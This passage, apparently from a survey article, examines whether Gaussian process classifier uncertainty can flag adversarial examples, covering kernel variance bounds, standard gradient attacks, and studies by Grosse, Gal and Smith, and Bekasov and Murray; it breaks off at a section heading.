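# Gaussian process uncertainty under adversarial attack

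## Gaussian process classifiers, adversarial examples and measures of uncertainty

A Gaussian process classifier is a statistical model that sorts inputs into classes and attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. Like a neural network, it learns from labelled examples. But an ordinary neural network ends its training with a single function, while a Gaussian process keeps a probability distribution over the many functions that could have produced the examples. Those functions have nearly the same values close to the training data and diverge far from it. In the literature, the model's uncertainty usually means the width of this spread.

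An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change to an image can be too small for a person to see. Neural networks often misclassify such inputs with high confidence, so their confidence is not a reliable way to detect the attack.

In 2017 researchers began to combine these two facts. If a Gaussian process becomes less certain away from its training data, and an adversarial example is an unusual input, then uncertainty should rise under attack. The attacker might still get the wrong label, but the system could refuse to answer or hand the case to a person. Whether this works depends on three easily confused things: whether the attack changes the label, whether the model is confident in the wrong label, and whether the variance (a measure of spread) is high enough to serve as a warning.

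Some of the encouragement came from an older kind of model, the shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only near a centre point. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked such a network using MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The attack raised the network's error rate to 55.4%, but its average confidence on the mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. On 10,000 images of random noise, the network never gave any digit a probability above one half.

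Shallow RBF networks generalise badly, and when Goodfellow and his co-authors tried to build deep ones, every version that resisted attack had a high error on its own training data. *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (2017) cites that difficulty and instead puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) returns to RBF networks and adds a threshold for rejecting doubtful inputs. In *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues explicitly hypothesised that adversarial examples lie further from the training data than ordinary test inputs do, and that a Gaussian process would therefore give them a higher variance. The assumption about distance is questionable, because a slight change to an input may not move it far by the model's own measure of distance.

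### Kernels, lengthscales and error bars

The standard textbook, Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), defines a Gaussian process in its second chapter, *Regression*, as a set of random variables such that any finite group of them has a joint Gaussian distribution. Each random variable is the value of an unknown function f at one input, so the values of f at any ten inputs have a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

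A mean function and a kernel fix the whole distribution. Most users set the mean function to zero and put their assumptions into the kernel, which says how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. The kernel that matters most in this literature is the squared exponential, also called the RBF kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here |x − x′| is the straight-line distance between the inputs, s² is the variance of the function before the model has any data, and ℓ is the lengthscale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. The correlation between the two function values is about 0.61 at a distance of one lengthscale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. At three lengthscales, the value at one input therefore carries almost no information about the value at the other.

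Learning consists of conditioning this distribution on the training data. One can picture it as drawing functions at random and throwing away those that disagree with the observations, although in practice a formula does the job at once. Take n training inputs with observed values y and observation noise of variance τ². Let K be the n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs, I the identity matrix, and c(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. Then the function value at x has a Gaussian distribution with

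mean: m(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input. The variance is the prior value k(x, x) minus a term for the information the training data provide about the function at x. Far from all the data, every entry of c(x) goes to zero, so the mean returns to zero and the variance returns to s², which is the basis for hoping that the variance can help detect adversarial examples.

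The outputs y appear in the mean but not in the variance. In regression, where the outputs are real numbers, the error bars therefore depend on where the training inputs lie, not on the outputs observed there. A Gaussian process can have narrow error bars in a region simply because many training inputs are nearby.

Users rarely know the right lengthscale in advance, so they usually choose the value that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data after averaging over all functions in the prior. *Regression* shows the effect of the lengthscale on data generated from a process with a lengthscale of 1. When the lengthscale is fixed at 0.3, the model fits nearly every wiggle as real structure, with a fitted noise level of 0.00005, and its error bars widen quickly between the data points. When it is fixed at 3, the model fits a slowly varying function and treats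 much of the variation as noise, with a fitted level of 0.89. The marginal likelihood is clearly highest at 1 among these three values. The same data can therefore yield quite different uncertainty at the same input, depending on the lengthscale.

### From a function to a class

A classifier has to output a class, not a real number. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the model keeps the Gaussian process over f and squashes the value of f into a probability between 0 and 1. The function f is called latent because it is never observed directly. The two common squashing functions are the logistic, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and the probit, Φ(f), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, point out that the two are very similar around zero. They differ in the tails, where the probit penalises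 a badly misclassified training example more heavily.

With the squashing step, Bayes' rule multiplies the Gaussian prior by one S-shaped factor for each training label, and each factor smoothly reduces the weight of function values with the wrong sign. The resulting posterior is skewed and has no closed formula. Random sampling can approximate it to any accuracy but is slow, so most users replace it with a similar Gaussian. The mean and variance formulas then take the same form as in regression, except that the noise term in the variance is replaced by one that depends on the approximation. The labels influence this term, so in classification the error bars are only roughly independent of the labels.

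Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, applied Laplace's method to the logistic model. The method finds the single peak of the true posterior and fits a Gaussian there with matching curvature. It is fast, but the peak represents a skewed distribution poorly. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, show that the peak stays near zero while most of the probability lies further out. Laplace's method therefore underestimates the magnitude of the latent function, and its predictions are "overly cautious".

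Expectation propagation replaces each label's S-shaped factor with a Gaussian one, then revisits the Gaussian factors in turn. At each visit it removes one, puts the exact factor back, computes the mean and variance of the result, and adjusts the Gaussian factor to reproduce them. It repeats this until the factors stop changing. Nickisch and Rasmussen compared it with several other methods and recommend it in almost all cases unless computing time is very short. In a small example with two training points, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each approximation and the true posterior, where zero is a perfect match. It was 0.557 for Laplace's method and 0.118 for expectation propagation, which equals the best possible Gaussian's result to three decimals.

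Gaussian processes also need approximations for large data sets, because the work required by the exact formulas grows with the cube of the number of training examples. Sparse methods use a much smaller set of representative inputs, called inducing points, and pass what the model learns through the function values at those points. The variance therefore depends on the locations of both the inducing points and the data. *Regression* gives results from one such method that used 4,096 inducing points for a robot-arm data set with 44,484 training cases.

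These choices affect how to interpret an experiment. A Laplace model that is underconfident on all inputs will also have high uncertainty on adversarial examples, so it will appear to detect them if it is tested only on those inputs.

### Latent mean, latent variance and predictive probability

A two-class Gaussian process classifier therefore produces three numbers for each input. The latent mean is its average estimate of f, and the latent variance is the spread of that estimate. The predictive probability is the probability of class +1 after averaging the squashed function over the whole spread. With the probit function and a Gaussian approximation, Kuss and Rasmussen give the average in closed form:

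probability of class +1 = Φ( mean / √(1 + variance) )

The model chooses class +1 if this exceeds one half and −1 otherwise, and its confidence is the probability of whichever class it chose. Some values worked out from the formula:

| Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability of +1 | Chosen class | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | +1 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.69 | +1 | 0.69 |
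| 1 | 99 | 0.54 | +1 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.31 | −1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.98 | +1 | 0.98 |

Down the first three rows, increasing variance moves the probability towards one half but never past it. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the latent mean alone decides the class. An attacker who wants a different label must therefore push the latent mean across zero. Higher variance can make the resulting wrong prediction less confident, but cannot prevent it.

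High latent variance does not always produce low confidence. In the last row the variance is as high as in the second, yet the confidence is 0.98 because the mean is large enough to outweigh it. Confidence can also be low without high variance. A latent mean of 0.5 with no variance gives the same 0.69 as a mean of 1 with a variance of 3. In a one-dimensional illustration by Nickisch and Rasmussen, the latent uncertainty is smallest at the boundary between the classes, where the class probability is one half. Low confidence and high latent variance are therefore different signals, and an experiment that measures one has not measured the other.

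The rule about the sign holds only for two classes. With three or more, each class has its own latent function, and a class with a wide spread can have the highest average probability without having the highest latent mean. The average also no longer has a closed form in general, as Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*.

### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

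Given an input x that the model classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that the model puts x + δ in a different class. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong class in advance, though there is only one wrong class when the model has two classes.

Three measures of the size of an adversarial change are in common use. The L0 size is the number of input features changed, the L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ size is the largest change to any single feature. The three can differ widely for the same change. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L0 size of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 by all three measures. The choice of measure matters more than usual for a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, because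 that kernel uses Euclidean distance.

Goodfellow and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why small changes to an input can change a model's output so much. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude a. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by ε·a·n. The L∞ size of the change is still ε, but its effect grows with the number of inputs. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the sum increases by almost 20. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

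That argument leads directly to their attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the model's training loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each component, and takes one step of size ε in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Projected gradient descent is the version that takes many smaller steps. Whenever a step moves the input beyond the permitted distance from the original, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted point.

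The Jacobian-based saliency map attack keeps the L0 size small instead. It uses the derivatives of the model's outputs to score each pixel by how much changing it would raise the target class relative to all the others, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes. It then alters the best-scoring pixel and repeats until the model gives the wrong answer or the attack reaches its pixel limit. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that the attack's inventors achieved a 97% success rate while changing 4.02% of the input features on average, but that the attack took considerable computing time.

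Carlini and Wagner's attacks minimise the size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the model misclassifies the input. The penalty is a loss designed to represent the attacker's aim directly, and *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) contrasts this with attacks that reuse the ordinary training loss. Versions exist for all three measures of size. Because the optimisation keeps shrinking the change, these attacks tend to stop just beyond the class boundary, whereas a fast gradient sign step uses the full ε even when a smaller change would be enough.

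How much a result means also depends on what the attacker knew. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example against one model and tries it on another. This often works between neural networks, but it is a weak test of a model that differs from the one used to build the example. Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples that had fooled a deep network and tested them on two shallow models. A softmax classifier, which is close to linear, gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 54.6% of the time, while an RBF network did so only 16.0% of the time. Much of that difference reflects how often each shallow model errs. Still, when they counted only the cases where both the deep network and the shallow model were wrong, the figures were 84.6% and 54.3%. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel might likewise resist many transferred attacks only because it makes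 different mistakes.

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target model, including its gradients. Grosse and colleagues derived white-box versions of the fast gradient sign and saliency map attacks for Gaussian process classifiers by differentiating the latent mean with respect to the input. These attacks ignore the variance, so even an attacker with full knowledge of the model may not be trying to evade a check on its uncertainty.

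An adaptive attacker knows that the defender will check the classifier's uncertainty, and searches for an input that the classifier mislabels but that still passes the check.

### Tests for trustworthy uncertainty

Trustworthy uncertainty is a different property from robustness. Patanè and colleagues call a classifier robust around an input if its decision stays the same throughout a given neighbourhood of that input. A model could fail that standard badly and still have uncertainty worth relying on, provided that it signalled the failures. Evidence can bear on four claims of this kind:

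- Confidence falls when the answer is wrong.
- Latent variance rises on attacked inputs.
- A threshold on the uncertainty catches attacks at a tolerable rate of false alarms.
- All of this still holds when the attacker knows about the threshold.

Goodfellow's RBF network misclassified more than half the attacked images, but its average confidence on those errors was only 1.2%. A two-class Gaussian process cannot match that figure, because a two-class model's confidence in its prediction never drops below 50%. The relevant measure is the gap between its confidence on clean inputs it classifies correctly and on attacked inputs it misclassifies, since a model with 60% confidence on both gives no warning of its errors.

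Grosse and colleagues put forward the variance claim as a hypothesis. A rise in the average is the easiest result to show, but it is weak evidence on its own because the two distributions can overlap almost entirely even when their averages differ.

A threshold is therefore needed, and Grosse and colleagues used a simple one. They found the interval containing 95% of the latent variances of ordinary test data and rejected any input whose variance fell outside it. They then did the same with the latent mean. Each check alone rejects about 5% of legitimate inputs by construction. That may be acceptable for a spam filter that passes doubtful messages to a second filter, but it is harder to accept where attacks are rare. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are adversarial and the threshold catches 9 of them, the system will also raise about 500 false alarms, so roughly one in 57 flagged inputs will be an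 attack.

The claim about informed attackers is the hardest to support, because the other three concern how attacked inputs look on average, while an adaptive attacker can make many attempts and keep one that escapes detection. Grosse and colleagues described their threshold as a first step and left adaptive attackers to later research.

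## What the mathematics predicts about variance under attack

The reasoning that led researchers to expect a warning can be laid out in three lines:

1. Adversarial examples lie further from the training data than ordinary inputs do.
2. With an RBF kernel, the latent variance is low near the training data and rises with distance from them.
3. So the latent variance should be higher on adversarial examples.

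Grosse and colleagues based the claim about distance on statistical tests showing that adversarial and ordinary inputs follow different distributions. That inference is shaky, because two distributions can differ without one being further from the training data. For example, an attack might concentrate its inputs along the boundary between two classes. Their distribution would differ greatly from the original, yet every attacked input could have training examples close by on both sides of the boundary.

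There is a known counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must lie where data are rare. Gilmer and colleagues built a data set from two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one for each class, and restricted their attack to points on the spheres. Every point on a sphere is equally likely under the data distribution, yet the attack still found confident mistakes. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, accept this as a refutation, but they also cite work by Li that detected adversarial MNIST digits by looking for low estimated density. So adversarial examples seem to lie far from the data for some attacks and data sets but not for others.

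Predictive variance increases as an input moves away from the training data, but slowly at first. With a squared-exponential kernel, a single noise-free training point and a prior variance of 1, the variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²), where ℓ is the lengthscale. That is 0.01 at a tenth of a lengthscale, 0.22 at half, 0.63 at one and 0.98 at two. An attack therefore has to move the input a substantial fraction of a lengthscale before the variance rises much.

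The variance in regression does not depend on the training outputs, so one can compute it over the whole input space before seeing any labels. Depending on the labels, the decision boundary could lie almost anywhere in that space and could even pass through the regions of lowest variance.

### A worked example with two training points

Take a one-dimensional regression with no noise, a lengthscale of 1 and a prior variance of 1. The training points are at 0, with target +1, and at 1, with target −1. The sign of the mean gives the class. The formulas for the mean and variance then reduce to:

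m(x) = 2.54 × [exp(−x²/2) − exp(−(x−1)²/2)]

v(x) = 1 − 1.58 × [a² + b² − 1.21ab], where a = exp(−x²/2) and b = exp(−(x−1)²/2)

| Input | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +0.44 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.7 | −0.44 | 0.021 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | −0.32 | 0.97 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 1.00 |

Moving the input from 0.3 to 0.7 flips the mean from +0.44 to −0.44, while the variance is 0.021 at both ends and stays at or below 0.030 in between. At an input of 3, the variance is 0.97. High variance therefore indicates that an input is far from the data, but an input can cross the decision boundary among the data while the variance stays low.

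The flip can also be confident. If the targets are +3 and −3, the mean goes from +1.32 to −1.32 and the variance does not change. The probit formula gives a confidence of 0.90 in one class before the flip and 0.90 in the other class after it.

This example illustrates the mechanism but is not a successful attack, because the move is large, at 40% of the distance between the training points, and an input at 0.7 really is closer to the negative example. The two variances also match exactly because the set-up is symmetric. We still need to check whether the mean can change faster than the variance in general.

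### How far the variance can move

It can, and the proof is short. The standard deviations of two random variables never differ by more than the standard deviation of their difference. Apply this to the function values at two inputs, f(x) and f(x′), after training, and write s(x) for the latent standard deviation, the square root of the latent variance. Then s(x) and s(x′) differ by at most the standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′). Conditioning a Gaussian on data never increases a variance, so this in turn is no larger than it was before training. With a prior variance of 1, the variance of f(x) − f(x′) before training is 1 + 1 − 2k(x, x′). Hence:

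|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) = √(2 − 2k(x, x′))

For an RBF kernel, d is about 0.10 for a move of a tenth of a lengthscale, 0.39 for four tenths, and 0.89 for a whole lengthscale. For small moves, d is almost exactly the distance moved divided by the lengthscale.

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proves that for every kernel, the square root of k(x, x) changes by at most d between two inputs. The posterior covariance is itself a kernel, so the result applies to it too. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023), a paper on controlling machines with learned models, uses the same d to bound changes in the posterior standard deviation.

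The limit on the mean involves the kernel's function space, which contains weighted sums of kernel bumps and the limits of such sums. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out the equivalences between Gaussian process methods and methods built on this space. Each function in the space has a norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel favours. Fiedler gives the classic result that a function in the space changes by at most its norm times d:

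|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ ‖m‖ × d(x, x′)

When there is no noise, ‖m‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y. In the worked example, ‖m‖ = 2.25, so moving from 0.3 to 0.7 can change the mean by at most 0.884. The actual change is 0.881. The standard deviation could change by up to 0.39 over the same move, but it is the same at 0.7 as at 0.3.

Both limits contain the same d, but the limit for the mean is also multiplied by the norm, which has no fixed upper bound and grows when training inputs with opposite labels lie close together. If the two training points in the example are a tenth of a lengthscale apart, the norm rises to 20. The mean then changes from +1 to −1 over that distance, while the variance between the points never exceeds 0.000003.

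These are upper limits, so they show that a steep mean is possible, but not that any particular trained classifier has one. Noise in the model, or a classifier's S-shaped likelihood, lets the mean fit some labels only approximately, which keeps the norm down.

The limit on the standard deviation also allows some increases in variance that are large enough to detect. A move of a tenth of a lengthscale from 0.3, where the variance is 0.021, could in principle raise the variance to 0.06. This is far below the prior variance of 1, but a threshold could still detect it if nearly all clean inputs had a variance of 0.02. How much the variance differs among clean inputs has to be measured.

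### Lengthscale and high dimension

Since d depends only on distance divided by lengthscale, a long lengthscale makes the variance less sensitive to small changes in the input. For a given norm, it also makes the mean less sensitive, so a long lengthscale can make a classifier more robust while making its variance less useful for detecting attacks.

With a short lengthscale, the variance rises quickly with distance from the training data, but it does so for ordinary new inputs as well as attacked ones. If the nearest training example is two lengthscales away and the others add little, an ordinary test input already has a variance of about 0.98, and an attack can add no more than 0.02. Detecting attacks by their variance therefore requires a lengthscale in a middle range, long enough that ordinary new inputs count as close to the data and short enough that attacked inputs do not. Such a range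 may not exist for a given data set. Even if it does, the lengthscale that maximises the marginal likelihood need not fall within it, since that criterion takes no account of attacks.

Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* that a Gaussian process classifier with long lengthscales behaves much like logistic regression, with almost linear responses. They say that a classifier with very short lengthscales may or may not be robust, depending on where the training data lie.

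If the 784 pixels of an image were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the typical distance between two images would be about √(784/6), or 11.4. Suppose the lengthscale is about that size, so that training images can affect predictions for other images. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 then moves an image by 2.8, a quarter of a lengthscale, and can change the standard deviation by at most 0.24. Turning one black pixel white moves the image by 1 and can change the standard deviation by at most 0.09. The pixels of real digits are not independent or uniform, and fitted lengthscales vary. One of Smith and colleagues' digit classifiers had a lengthscale of 4.0, chosen by maximum likelihood, so flipping a single pixel would move an image by a quarter of a lengthscale.

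High dimension also helps the attacker change the mean without changing the variance. To a first approximation, keeping the variance constant leaves 783 of the 784 dimensions free, whereas a one-dimensional input can only move left or right. An attacker can take the gradient of the mean, subtract the part that lies along the gradient of the variance, and follow what remains. This fails only if the two gradients lie nearly along the same line. HCLU examples, which are adversarial inputs optimised for high confidence and low uncertainty, are found by numerical search with the same aim.

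Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how strange an image is. If a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall shifts sideways by one pixel, 40 pixels change completely and the image moves a Euclidean distance of 6.3. That is more than twice as far as it moves when an attacker changes every pixel by 0.1. With an RBF kernel on raw pixels, variance can therefore rise more for a harmless shift than for an attack.

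One response is to measure uncertainty on the features that a trained network computes, where harmless changes should matter less. *USAD* (2026) does this with two statistics, neither of which requires a Gaussian process. One compares the spread of a set of suspect inputs in the network's feature space with the spread of clean inputs. The other adds small random noise to each input and measures how much its features scatter, on the assumption that adversarial examples scatter more. The first statistic requires only that an attack change how concentrated the inputs are, which is a weaker assumption than that adversarial examples lie far from the data. But because it applies to a set of inputs, it would not by itself settle whether a particular image is an attack.

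### When the mean is already near zero

Smith and colleagues chose not to use the variance in their robustness analysis. They grant that it can help detect off-the-shelf attacks. But they argue that with an RBF kernel and a reasonable lengthscale, the latent mean is usually near zero wherever the model is uncertain, so accounting for the variance would be "of limited benefit". A latent mean near zero already gives a class probability near one half.

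Smith and colleagues ran into this effect when they attacked their own classifiers. The saliency map attack sets the most influential pixels to extreme values, which works well on a neural network. On a Gaussian process, it often moved the image away from the training data, where the mean fell back towards zero, so the attack could not reach the threshold for a confident mistake. They set that threshold at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the latent function's values at the training data. To reach it, they had to search along each chosen pixel's range instead of jumping to an extreme value.

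The worked example mostly supports them. At an input of 4, the mean is −0.03 and the confidence is about 0.51, with or without the variance. The in-between region is less clear. At 2, the mean is −1.20, larger in magnitude than at the training point, because the model continues the downward trend before returning to zero. The variance there is 0.55, and including it lowers the confidence only from 0.88 to 0.83. As a separate alarm, though, a variance of 0.55 is easy to distinguish from 0.02. The variance also distinguishes between two inputs with low confidence, 0.5, which is a borderline case among familiar data, and 4, which is unfamiliar. Smith and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against using variance to adjust confidence than against setting a threshold on the variance.

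An attacker who wants a confident mistake has a reason to stay near the data, where the variance is low. Grosse and colleagues point out that moving a predicted probability from p to 1 − p is easiest when the variance is zero. By the probit formula, 95% confidence requires a latent mean of 1.64 when the variance is zero and 2.33 when it is 1. Aiming for high confidence therefore tends to push the attack toward low variance.

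### Conditions that rule out adversarial examples

Gal and Smith ask what conditions a model would need to meet to have no adversarial examples. They work with Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. A Bayesian network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. The argument applies to any model that meets the same conditions.

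Under their definition, an input is adversarial if it lies far from the training data and still gets a confident prediction, or if a small change takes it from a confident prediction of one class to a confident prediction of another. A prediction is confident if its probability is above 1 − ε. They suggest ε = 0.1, so a change of label at 60% confidence does not count.

The theorem assumes that no training input carries both labels, and it then needs two conditions:

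- **Invariance.** The model gives the same output under every transformation that leaves the true class unchanged, such as small shifts of an image. It also fits the training data perfectly, with probability 1 for the correct class.
- **Uncertainty elsewhere.** Around each training input, and each transformed copy of it, there is a ball within which the model stays confident. Outside all these balls, the model's uncertainty about its own function must exceed a fixed level.

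The measure of uncertainty is the mutual information between the network's weights and the unknown label, which equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. It is large when the networks disagree and small when they all agree that the case is a toss-up. The required level is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε, which is 0.33 nats for ε = 0.1.

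The proof starts from the continuity of the output, which guarantees a ball of confident predictions around each training input. An input inside a ball gets the same class as the training input at its centre, so it is classified correctly. Outside the balls, the entropy of the prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so the probability must lie between ε and 1 − ε, and the prediction is not confident. Every input is therefore either classified correctly or predicted without confidence, so none is adversarial.

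The second condition already contains much of the conclusion, as Gal and Smith acknowledge. They stress that theirs is not an "existence" proof, and that some Gaussian processes will not qualify because their uncertainty grows too slowly or not at all. The proof also assumes that the true class is constant within each ball. It requires no minimum gap between balls of opposite classes, so a short step could lead from one to the other.

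Real Gaussian process classifiers fail these conditions in several ways. An RBF kernel on raw pixels lacks the required invariance, as the shifted stroke showed. Gal and Smith mention that convolutional Gaussian processes can build some of this invariance into the kernel. They say that a Bayesian model without the invariance can still avoid adversarial examples on the spheres, but only by giving uncertain predictions almost everywhere except at its training points. A probit or logistic classifier also never gives a training example a probability of exactly 1, though a value very close to 1 might work nearly as well.

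The uncertainty condition is harder to meet. At the midpoint of the worked example, treating the mean and variance as those of a probit classifier, the mutual information is only about 0.01, against the required 0.33, because nearly all the plausible functions agree on a prediction of about 50%. Far from the data the mutual information rises to 0.19, which is still too low, so with a prior variance of 1 this model meets the condition nowhere. A much larger prior variance, such as the 202 used in Smith and colleagues' digit classifier, solves the problem far from the data but does not make the functions disagree at a boundary that nearby data have firmly established. The theorem offers no protection when the condition is missed, though this does not prove that adversarial examples exist, since a 50% prediction is harmless under the definition.

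#### The experiments on synthetic digits

To test the idea, Gal and Smith built a data set of images whose true probability they knew. They trained a generative network that turns points on a two-dimensional map into MNIST-like digits, kept three classes (0, 1 and 4), and defined a density over the map for each. They drew 5,000 points and turned them into training images. When they attacked an ordinary network with gradient steps, the density of the images fell on average as they became adversarial, even while they still looked like the originals, so adversarial examples on this data set moved away from the data distribution.

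For the Bayesian network they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approximates the true posterior closely but is too slow for large models. Its mutual information correlated strongly with density, as the theory requires: it was high where images were rare. Gal and Smith then attacked it with a momentum-based gradient method that had won a 2017 competition, and compared the results with random noise of the same size:

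| Network | Largest pixel change | Attack changes label | Noise changes label | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Bayesian | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

At the larger size, the attack fooled the ordinary network 97% of the time and left it almost certain of its wrong answers. Against the Bayesian network, the attack did only somewhat better than noise, and the network's entropy was high. This is good evidence that accurate Bayesian inference can help. But noise alone changed the Bayesian network's label 23% of the time, against 3% for the ordinary network, so some of its apparent resistance to attack comes with a general sensitivity to disturbance. Its entropy was also nearly as high after noise as after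 the attack, which would make it hard to tell the two apart. The attack also tried only to change the label, not to keep the uncertainty low.

The results were worse with dropout, an approximation that needs little compute. It randomly switches off parts of the network and treats the variation in the outputs as uncertainty. On real MNIST digits, Gal and Smith found "holes", regions far from the data where the dropout network was confident and the sampled network was not. They searched the map for such holes and produced meaningless images that the dropout network classified with over 90% probability in 76% of attempts, compared with 60% for a gradient attack, though they made only 15 images.

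Combining several dropout networks filled some of the gaps in their uncertainty estimates. On photographs of cats and dogs, mutual information separated attacked from clean images with a score of 0.63 for one dropout network and 0.77 for a group of five, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were slightly lower, 0.61 and 0.74, on attacks that changed the label. These scores are too low for dependable detection, even against an attack that does not take uncertainty into account.

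*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacks the uncertainty itself. The target was a small Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained on MNIST by variational inference, which is also an approximation. The test mixed MNIST digits with unfamiliar images, kept the inputs with the lowest entropy and measured accuracy on those. Before the attack, this filter worked well and kept mostly digits. Afterwards, accuracy fell sharply at every threshold. Making familiar images look uncertain was easier than making unfamiliar ones look certain, which somewhat helps a system that relies on uncertainty to refuse unfamiliar inputs. But stronger changes to the unfamiliar images did steadily lower their entropy.

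### The effect of the prior

Neither study shows how much of the trouble comes from poor approximations and how much from the model itself. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) separates the two by using the concentric spheres again, this time in 500 dimensions with 1,000 training points. Its model is logistic regression on the squares of the coordinates. The model can represent the correct spherical boundary, which has equal weights on all the squares, but also many ellipsoids. A Gaussian prior on the weights makes it a Gaussian process classifier whose kernel is linear in the squared coordinates.

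They searched each sphere for the input with the highest probability of the wrong class. For methods that average many sampled models, they also drew a fresh set of models and tested it on the same input:

| Method | Average probability of true class, clean inputs | Highest wrong-class probability found | Same inputs, fresh set of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single best fit with penalty | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
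| Laplace's method | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Posterior sampling, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

The single best-fit model classified 100,000 validation points almost perfectly, but the attack still found an input that the model misclassified with near certainty. Averaging models fitted to resampled versions of the training data (the bootstrap) barely helped, and a new ensemble also misclassified the same inputs.

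Sampling from the posterior cut the highest wrong-class probability to 0.558, which still changes the label but is not a confident mistake. A fresh sample gave the same input a wrong-class probability of only 0.205, so the attack had partly exploited the particular models in the first sample. These inputs lie exactly on the spheres the data come from, but the model is still uncertain about them because 1,000 points cannot cover a 500-dimensional sphere. The variance depends only on closeness to training examples, so an input can be typical of the data distribution and still have high variance.

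Laplace's method is also overcautious here. It gives clean inputs a probability of only 0.501, so its low probability under attack means little. Bekasov and Murray trace this overcaution to a posterior that is nearly flat around its peak, because many steep boundaries fit the data equally well. Laplace's method matches the curvature at the peak, so its Gaussian is far too wide.

The last row of the table uses a new prior that centres all the weights on a shared unknown value instead of zero, so the model can learn that the weights are similar. This adds a term to the Gaussian process kernel. Apart from the scaling of the features, the term depends only on each input's distance from the centre, which is what separates the classes. Clean inputs now get a probability of 1.000, up from 0.976, and the worst input found gets 0.341 for the wrong class, so its label no longer changes.

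The better prior made the model both more confident on clean inputs and harder to fool, which adjusting a threshold could not have done. Bekasov and Murray say that the data favour this prior, but that their knowledge of the problem led them to try it. The relevant symmetry is obvious for spheres, but nobody can write down every change to a photograph or a piece of malware that preserves its class, and a standard RBF kernel encodes hardly any of these changes.

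## Experiments with attacks that ignore the model's uncertainty

In 2017 Grosse and colleagues tested their variance hypothesis on four two-class tasks, using attacks designed to change the predicted label while ignoring the model's uncertainty. Their Gaussian process classifier used an RBF kernel on raw features, so it lacked the problem-specific knowledge that helped the model on the concentric spheres.

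They withdrew the paper in January 2019. In their note, they call its reasoning incomplete and refer readers to their later work, in which a modified attack breaks the thresholds. The measurements still show how particular attacks affected particular models. The attackers in these tests were not trying to avoid the alarm, yet it sometimes failed, and when it worked, it may have done so for that reason alone.

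### Tasks, models and sources of attacks

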